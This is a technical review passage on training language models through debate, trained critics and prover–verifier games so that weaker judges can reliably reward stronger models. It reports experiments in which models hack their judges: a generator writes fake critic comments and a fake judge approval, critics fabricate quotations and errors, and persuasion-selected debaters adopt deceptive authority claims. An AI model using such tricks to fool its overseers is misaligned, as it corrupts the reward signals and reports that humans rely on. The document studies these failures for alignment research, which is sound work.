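The trained debater beat its earlier, imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debater (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy rose both on questions the untrained debater would have answered correctly and on those it would have answered incorrectly. The debater's reward did not use the correct answers. Because the judge was fixed, the improvement must have come from the arguments.

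Consultants trained by the same method also became more convincing. The judge believed them 36% of the time at first and eventually about half the time, but it got no better at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones. Its accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, was as follows:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with their scores combined | 72% |
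| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points remained when judges read independent arguments for both answers instead of a debate. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can answer the other, as after two-turn debates.

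Having an opponent also changed what the models learned. In one-turn debates, the judge sees the same format as with two consultants side by side, so only the training differs. Judge accuracy was the same at first, but in the second half of training it was higher with the debaters at every checkpoint. The final difference was not statistically significant. In the two-turn version, training nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in the final version's second speech repeated ones from its first. The debaters may have learned to quote more because an argument without evidence looks weaker beside a well-supported one.

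Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned habits that worked only on their training judge. GPT-4o, which had not been trained for this task, judged the same models. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had exploited peculiarities of the training judge more than the debaters had. It is weaker evidence that the debaters had exploited no weaknesses at all, because both judges come from the same developer and may share some.

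### Evolving strategies for persuasion or truth

Reedi and colleagues asked whether rewarding persuasion works better than rewarding correct verdicts directly. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters as both debaters and judges, keeping the weights fixed and evolving only the debaters' instructions. The first generation had 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they ranked the instructions in a tournament, discarded the lower half of each family, and had a language model write variations on the rest.

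In the persuasion runs, an instruction rose in the ranking by winning debates. In the truth runs, pairs of instructions rose together when the judge chose the correct answer, so these runs needed an answer key. Reedi and colleagues then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The difference, the *generalisation gap*, was smaller or more negative for persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and question set, by up to 13.94 percentage points.

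That advantage came from the smallest model with three training and three test questions, where one question is worth 33 points of accuracy. With 100 questions, the differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and one of the three favoured truth. The confidence intervals came from resampling the 15 best strategies, so they don't show how much the results would change with other questions. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since instructions not shaped by the training questions would have no gap. The paper's more modest claim about accuracy is that persuasion frequently matched or exceeded truth on new questions.

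The relationship between winning and accuracy is more relevant to fixed judges. In one persuasion run with the smallest model and 10 questions, an instruction's Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. Unlike the other three studies, this one did not mark which quotations were genuine for the judge, so the correlation may be a sign that debate can work without such marks. But the sample included a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which would strengthen almost any correlation between skill and accuracy.

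Selection for persuasion also favoured some deceptive instructions. In a run with 100 questions, logic-based instructions led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The surviving deceptive instructions told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and claim widespread agreement. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

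### Why the gains may not last

Verified quotations probably explain much of the improvement. When Khan and colleagues removed them in one test, the judge became less accurate because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. In another test, the judge was much more accurate when debaters could use only quotations than when they could use both quotations and arguments. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side on balance. As the debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues quoted more, they also gave the judge more of the story it was missing.

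This helps when a judge lacks information that a program can authenticate. It would help less if the judge had all the information but couldn't follow the reasoning, as with a difficult proof. Arnesen and colleagues cite earlier work by Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which debate helped more with reading comprehension than with other reasoning tasks.

The correct side may also have benefited from the models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and they warn that models trained to be helpful and honest may not represent deceptive ones. Training that rewards only winning should gradually remove such concessions. Arnesen and colleagues' four-point gain shows that the correct side can keep its advantage through some training of this kind, but not how long that advantage would last with more training.

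None of the four studies applied much optimisation. Choosing among 16 arguments corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 per argument by the best-of-*n* formula in the previous section, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10. Radhakrishnan reported 50 steps of reinforcement learning, Arnesen and colleagues used about 15,000 pairs of speeches, and Reedi and colleagues changed only the prompts. Accuracy could rise over this range and still fall with further optimisation, as happened in the reward-model experiments.

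The comparison with consultancy is more informative because it holds the kind of optimisation roughly constant. Consultants made the judge less accurate in one study and no more accurate in another, while debaters made it more accurate in both. An opponent therefore seems to give a fixed judge some protection. How much of that protection remains under heavier reinforcement learning depends on whether a capable debater can find a flaw in the judge that helps the wrong side more than the right one. These older, lightly trained models may not have found one. The 2026 mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues put more pressure on the judge, and their debaters have no hidden story to quote from.

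## Reinforcement learning of debaters against a fixed judge

A developer who wants the reward to adapt during training doesn't have to update the judge. In generator–critic debate, the judge's weights stay fixed, but the judge reads a criticism along with each solution, and training changes the critic that writes it. Let *J*(*x*, *a*, *c*) be the probability that the judge accepts answer *a* to question *x* after reading criticism *c*. At training step *t*, the generator can expect a reward of

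$$
r_t(x,a) = \sum_c \pi_t(c \mid x,a)\, J(x,a,c)
$$

where π_t(*c* | *x*, *a*) is the probability that the current critic writes *c*. The function *J* never changes, but *r*_t changes whenever the critic does.

The judge in the earlier example accepts emphatic wrong answers 90% of the time and plain correct ones 80% of the time. Suppose a critic learns to point out the errors behind the emphasis, and acceptance falls to 50% for the emphatic wrong answers and 70% for the plain correct ones. Correct answers then receive more reward, so further training favours them without any labels. But the critic is rewarded for every rejection, so it may also learn to get correct answers rejected.

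### The Gemini experiments

Kenton and colleagues tested this idea in the game described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. They name their protocols after the order of the speakers. In A, the generator presents a solution alone; in AB, a critic then criticises it; and in ABA, the generator also answers the critic. The judge always rules on whether the final answer in the original solution is correct, even if the reasoning is poor.

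One model plays both roles under different prompts, and training on either role updates the same weights. In each game, the program picks one turn to train. It generates the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and compares the rewards they lead to. Both players can reason privately at length. The critic's visible text is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for going over grows with the excess.

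The judge model itself solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic (A) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic (AB) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% |

Using unrounded figures, the critic recovered this share of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key:

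$$
\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%
$$

The share is quite uncertain because the RLVR peak comes from a single run. If that peak had been one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

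After the peak, the critic largely prevented the reward hacking seen in the single-player runs. The judge's MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key would probably train past the peak, so debate's advantage in practice could be much larger than two points.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none used the lower rate. A baseline that learned this slowly would also have taken longer to start hacking the judge. Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the debate runs reached a higher accuracy than the baseline did at any point, and in games between checkpoints, both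 players appeared to have largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. A baseline trained at the reduced rate would show how much of the difference remains.

### What the players learned to write

Without a critic, the generator learned to write the verdict itself. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left, because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9,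 which makes 704 orders in total.

Below this solution, the generator wrote comments posing as a critic who was not in the game, including "Bob can't find flaws", and then wrote an approval posing as the judge. The real judge repeated the flawed argument and accepted the answer. About 90% of outputs contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

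These tricks carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the RLVR model did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, but rewards from the judge fell less. A judge's weaknesses are probably much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from even a small number of exploitable training problems and use it everywhere.

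The generator did not impersonate anyone in the later stages of debate training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often found real gaps. In one case, the generator had minimised an expression at a value its variables could not reach. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution. The critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. When the critic invented an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

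Two simpler alternatives to adding a critic failed in the single-player game. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions made them easier to compare but led to faster reward hacking. Requiring numbered steps of limited length made solutions easier to follow but lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply than in the baseline.

### Weaker judges and unrestrained critics

Kenton and colleagues expected debate to matter more for a judge that couldn't solve the problems alone. They weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The judge's MCC held up best in ABA and worst in A, and accuracy on held-out problems followed the same order. Debaters trained against the weakened judge with a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as those trained against the standard judge without one. In preliminary runs, adding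 a rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts stayed reliable without one.

In AB, the critic relied on made-up quotations from the solution and false claims that the generator had misread the problem, and these easily swayed the weakened judge. In ABA, the generator replied with capital letters and accusations, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did in AB. The rebuttal may have helped by giving the judge a reason to doubt the critic.

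The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a separate post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They add that the critic has a structural advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, whereas the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. They now regard judge hacking as the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players.

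A 150-word limit removes an advantage that the researchers had noticed, but a subtle error may take longer to explain, and a critic that cannot explain it may leave it unchallenged. Even with the limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable. A critic could also find a different weakness in the judge that takes only a few words to exploit.

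Kenton and colleagues tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they intend to deploy only the generator's first response. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case whatever the facts. Bluffing serves its purpose if it makes the generator write solutions that can withstand any attack. But the critic and generator share weights in these experiments, so training the critic to bluff also changes the deployed model. Separate models would avoid this problem but need twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether debate training affects deception outside the game.

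### Paying the critic for the truth

A critic might behave better if it were rewarded for correct verdicts instead of rejections. Kenton and colleagues tested this on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash generator, using the answer key to reward the critic, something they had otherwise avoided. In one version, the critic only classified each solution as correct or incorrect. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so it could recognise many errors.

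In the other version, the critic was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and expose incorrect ones. Its reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from or that the judge may stick too closely to its initial judgment. The two reward curves aren't directly comparable, because the other critic was rewarded for its own correctness rather than the judge's. Still, the contrast suggests a limit on what a trained critic can do. The critic can affect the verdict only through *J*, so if *J* doesn't respond to good arguments, a better critic will not help much. The judge's instructions may have added to the difficulty. It rules on the final answer, so even after spotting a flaw in the reasoning, it may still have to work out the correct answer itself.

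### Better solutions from a worse judge

Another group ran similar experiments at about the same time and saw more judge hacking. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the debate, the generator gave a solution and the critic criticized it. A longer version added a rebuttal by the generator and a final response by the critic. The published results come from a single random seed, and the group put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the baseline without a critic.

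The generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than the baseline and worse than RLVR. But in the longer version, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. With the Qwen model itself as judge, the same trend was slower and milder.

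An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct | 70% | 85% |
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 40% | 10% |
| Generator's average reward | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Judge accuracy | 81% | 39% |
| Judge MCC | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The algorithm in the MATH experiments compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same question. For a question on which half the attempts are correct, the average early in training is 0.65, and a correct attempt scores 0.25 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. Late in training, the average is 0.20 and the differences are 0.10. The critic has made the judge far less accurate and weakened the training signal, which still favours correct solutions. The signal would disappear if the judge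 became equally likely to accept correct and wrong solutions, for example by rejecting everything.

Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues instructed both players in one of the Gemini experiments to mislead the weakened judge. The generator gradually stopped following its instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic fabricated errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The generator still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with the weakened judge.

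A developer who only wants a better generator may therefore be able to tolerate a critic that fools the judge. But without an answer key, it is hard to tell how much the critic is doing this. A fall in the generator's reward could mean that the critic is exposing more errors or that it is getting more correct solutions rejected.

### Why the results differed

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation, meaning that the task left too little room for improvement. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, and they regard the other group's 768-token limit on the model's reasoning as an artificial handicap. Saturation could plausibly encourage spurious criticism, because the critic has few real errors to find. But this explanation fits the Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect at the start, better than the Llama judge,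 whose problem was more severe.

The other group blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic gained only from rejection, earned nothing for honesty, and always spoke last. The first two conditions also applied in the Gemini experiments, and all three applied in AB, where the judge's verdicts held up well. Letting the critic speak last therefore doesn't ruin debate by itself. It may still do harm, since the Llama judge deteriorated most clearly in the version where the critic could reverse itself after the rebuttal. The weakened judge also did better in ABA, where the generator spoke last, than in AB.

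The length of the criticism is probably a larger part of the explanation. A 768-token message is several times longer than the most generous limit in the Gemini experiments. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limits but kept the same models and the same kind of problems, their critic took over too, which saturation can't explain. The judge's ability also matters. The takeover was slower with the stronger judge on MATH, and the weakened Gemini judge accepted bluffs that the standard judge usually rejected. Running the MATH experiments with a 100-word limit would be a simple way to test the role of length.

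### Whether the critic has to be trained

If the benefit comes from a critic that adapts, a fixed critic shouldn't be enough. In the formula at the start of this section, a fixed critic makes *r*_t an unchanging reward again. The judge and critic may be harder to fool together than the judge alone, but the generator can still search for their shared weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. They conclude that the critic must be trained alongside the generator, but give no figures for these runs.

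Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, reached a different result by selecting among outputs instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each criticism. This took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the exchange and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

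With all the outputs in hand, the researchers could calculate the effect of selecting more or less strongly for each player. Rank *N* solutions from worst (1) to best (*N*) by the judge's score. If the generator draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the highest-scoring one, the solution with rank *k* is chosen with probability

$$
P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n
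$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic follows the same rule with the ranking reversed, because lower scores are better for it. The calculation first gives every solution an expected score against criticisms of a chosen strength, then uses those scores to select among the solutions.

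The tests covered 28 questions from three sources: programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, and theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the critic's best attack out of ten barely changed accuracy further in any of the three areas. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and ARC but hurt on Lean.

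Some questions differed from the average. Stronger selection of the critic helped on half of the ten programming questions, because the best attacks included a numerical test that the program failed. On one question, the critic never found a working test, and stronger selection lowered accuracy.

One of the successful attacks is less impressive than it appears, because the critic's own calculation was wrong. The program under review used an incorrect formula for the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a small network. For a centre connected to two outer points, the formula gives 6 steps. The winning critic gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step from the centre to the first outer point and then an average of four more to reach the second. The judge was right to reject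 the program, but selection had found the most convincing test, and a critic can be equally convincing about a program that works.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether optimising the critic is useful. Selecting one output in ten corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.4, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger. The method also optimises for each question separately, so it can't find a trick that works across questions, such as impersonating the judge. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers found that extra criticisms helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them. Picking the most damaging criticism added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by sampling several criticisms from an untrained critic.

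The two results may both be right. A generator that has had little optimisation hasn't yet learned to get past a fixed critic, so training the critic makes little difference. After many steps of reinforcement learning, the generator may have learned how, and then only a critic that keeps changing can continue to catch it. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that the gains may appear only once the generator starts to exploit the untrained critic. The frozen-critic runs fit this explanation, but without curves from them it's unclear whether those critics worked for a while and then failed or never helped.

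### When a critic helps a weak judge

Training is only worth attempting if the judge can use criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when judges can do so, without training any models. They paired a stronger model, which wrote both solutions and criticisms, with a weaker judge. The critic could agree with a solution. In their version of consultancy, the generator argued for its own solution instead of an assigned one.

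They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. F1 for correct solutions is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the formula for wrong ones is analogous. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly on macro-F1, as it does on MCC. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

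| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verdicts with independent checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
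| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking claims itself. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results don't show whether either would be enough alone. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, so that difference was not enough for success.

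Where the critic helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the generator to repeat it. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant in two programming pairings, but it didn't close the gap, so extra text from the stronger model doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

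Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate to assign rewards. For reinforcement learning, a single check at the start may not be enough. Their critic gave its honest assessment, and the successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A critic rewarded with 1 − *r*, however, soon stops agreeing with correct solutions, as both sets of mathematics experiments showed. It may still detect errors as well as before, but its criticism no longer shows which solutions it considers correct, and a judge that has come to rely on that assessment will reject correct work.

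## Alternating training of provers and verifiers

Prover–verifier games train the prover and the verifier, which acts as the judge, in turn on problems whose answers are known. Retraining the judge on the arguments that fooled it changes how it responds to them, whereas a trained critic can change only what a fixed judge reads.

### Why the order of moves matters

Anil and colleagues worked out the equilibria of eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. A strategy is a rule that covers every possible problem, such as the full set of a network's weights. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing its own, given the order of moves. Ideally, the equilibria would be exactly the complete and sound protocols.

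| Order of choices | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, with the problem revealed after the verifier's choice (2 versions) | Yes | Yes | Nothing, in theory |
| Both at once, then the problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, then the problem | No | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
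| Any order in which the verifier knows the problem before choosing (4 versions) | No | No | The verifier states the answer without learning to check anything |

A small example from their proofs shows why the prover shouldn't go first. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must report it without seeing it. The prover always wants the report to be 1. The prover can either send the input or always send the symbol 2. Its loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to 1.

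If the prover commits first to telling the truth, the verifier learns to read its messages perfectly and assigns zero probability to 1 when the input is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover commits to always sending 2, the verifier can do no better than 50%, and the prover's loss is only 1. The prover therefore always sends 2, which reveals nothing about the input. But if the verifier commits first to accepting only the message 1, a truthful prover succeeds on half the inputs and one that always sends 2 never succeeds.

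The logarithmic loss penalises guaranteed rejection so heavily that a prover moving first does better by hiding the answer. If it instead maximised its chance of acceptance, it would succeed half the time with either strategy and would have no reason to prefer hiding the answer.

When both players choose at once, they can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends useless ones, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

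Training a verifier to move first in the strict sense takes a lot of computation, because each update must account for how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues therefore alternated ordinary updates to the prover and verifier, a method for finding an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also an equilibrium of that game, but the reverse doesn't hold, so they needed the frozen-verifier test described earlier to see what training had found. In that test, they trained the prover further and also optimised the messages directly.

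They ran this test on a 16-symbol version of the message game and on a visual search task. In the search task, a 10 × 10 image contained a small plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier had to identify the colour while seeing only part of the image. The prover suggested where to look. It learned to point to the plus sign when the colour favoured its side, and to the most misleading patch otherwise. The verifier learned to reject these misleading patches.

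On both tasks, the frozen verifier accepted every case where the right answer was yes. It rejected all or nearly all of the others, scoring 0.99 when the messages in the search task were optimised directly and 1.0 in the other tests. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0. This measure appears as precision in the results, but also as specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, in the accompanying text. Specificity fits the numbers, since a verifier that accepts every true case can't have zero precision.

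The verifier's performance on the search task fluctuated throughout training, and the reported figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs. Alternating training can produce a robust verifier on a toy problem, but a developer would have to test checkpoints for robustness rather than assume the last one is good.

The theory also becomes weaker without Anil and colleagues' assumption that some verifier never errs. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that when the verifier can answer at random and some errors are allowed, a protocol can be an equilibrium without being valid, or valid without being an equilibrium. This is because the verifier minimises its average loss, whereas soundness limits its error on every problem. If one kind of problem is very common, the verifier may do best by judging it correctly and letting the prover fool it on rarer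 ones. Hammond and Adam-Day make equilibria correspond to valid protocols again by defining each player's loss by its worst case, but ordinary training on sampled problems optimises the average.

### Checkability as a game

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues carried out the most detailed experiment with language models, using only grade-school word problems. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to spot any error. As a proxy for legibility, they measured how well a small verifier could check the solutions.

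Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. A prover π from a class of models *H* is checkable if it meets two conditions:

$$
\text{Completeness: } \; c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \; \text{ for every } x
$$

$$
\text{Soundness: } \; c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \; \text{ for every } x \text{ and every } \pi' \in H
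$$

Soundness is limited to *H* because the question is whether a user can trust solutions from that kind of model. Completeness requires the prover to be convincing and always correct.

Write *h*(*x*) for the solution of the helpful prover and *s*(*x*) for that of the sneaky one. The verifier minimises its average classification loss over both:

$$
L_V = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\big]
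$$

where ℓ is zero only when the score equals the true label. The prover, which plays both roles, maximises

$$
R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x)))\big]
$$

The second argument of *r* is 1 when the solution fits the role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. The reward has to satisfy two conditions for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂:

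$$
r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0), \qquad\qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \;\text{ if }\; v_1 > v_2
$$

Under the first condition, a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, even if the other is more convincing. Under the second, when two solutions both fit the role, the more convincing one gets the higher reward.

By the theorem, the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If both hold, the verifier makes no errors and the helpful prover already earns the maximum. The sneaky prover can't improve, because every wrong solution scores 0 and submitting a correct one would violate its role. If soundness fails, some wrong solution scores above 0, and a sneaky prover whose wrong solutions score 0 would gain by switching to it. The verifier would then make an error that a better verifier would avoid.

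Real models violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The proof allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas language models produce random outputs and can learn only some mappings. Nothing guarantees that gradient training will find an equilibrium, so Kirchner and colleagues aim for an approximate, local one. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power may be unable to avoid errors, and the experiment has to test whether it can come close.

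### One round of training

The prover and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths problems, and gave each player a different half of the training problems. They split the problems so that the verifier could not memorise the answers to the prover's problems and score its solutions without checking the steps.

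Each round then has four steps.

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each source. In round 0, all of them come from the base prover, the model before any game training. In later rounds, solutions from each earlier round's prover replace some of these, while the total per problem stays the same.
2. The verifier trains on these solutions, starting again from its initial weights.
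3. The researchers freeze the verifier. The prover also returns to its initial weights and trains by reinforcement learning on its own half of the problems, with a randomly assigned role each time and a small drift penalty.
4. Training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new prover's solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

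For step 2, the verifier gives each solution an unrestricted score *V*, and its loss for a correct solution *z*⁺ and an incorrect one *z*⁻ is

$$
-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-))}}
$$

plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. Only the difference between the two scores matters in the main term, so the verifier learns to rank solutions to the same problem.

According to OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), this cycle forces the prover to try different strategies, because a trick from one round no longer works on the next verifier. Keeping solutions from all earlier rounds in the mixture should also help the verifier keep detecting old tricks while it learns new ones.

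In each round, the prover responds to a fixed verifier, as in the verifier-first game. But in the theoretical game, the verifier chooses its strategy by anticipating the prover's best response. In alternating training, the verifier learns only from past attacks, so it can still be vulnerable to one that no earlier prover has tried.

Within a round, the scores of the helpful and sneaky provers rose steadily, but their accuracy did not rise or fall steadily. The helpful prover usually became more accurate, then less accurate near the end, possibly because it shares weights with the sneaky prover. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

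### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions of the prover's reward. Their main one, *signed relative convincingness*, starts by subtracting the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. Write *V*′ for the result. Then

$$
R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}
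$$

In *correctness-gated convincingness*, the prover's reward is the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role and −2 otherwise. The third version, *iterative Goodharting*, has no roles, and the reward is always the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model.

The table applies the three rewards to four solutions by a helpful prover, with invented scores that average 0.2.

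| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.0 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.2 | −1 | −2 | −1.2 |

The signed relative reward breaks the theorem's first condition because a convincing wrong solution earns −0.8 while an unconvincing correct one earns −1. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to prioritize persuasion over keeping to the assigned role, and it worked best. The correctness-gated reward satisfies both conditions but gave worse results. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

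They suspect that the gated reward made the two roles adopt distinct styles early on, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking it. But they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed relative reward and reused it for the gated one, so the tuning may explain part of the difference. The comparison still shows that satisfying the theorem's conditions on the reward doesn't guarantee useful training.

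### How robust the verifier became

The growing number of steps could be a side effect of having one model play both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers, using three rewards. Under the Goodharting reward, an attacker sought only a high score, and it succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%. Under the other two, an attacker played only the sneaky role, and it succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

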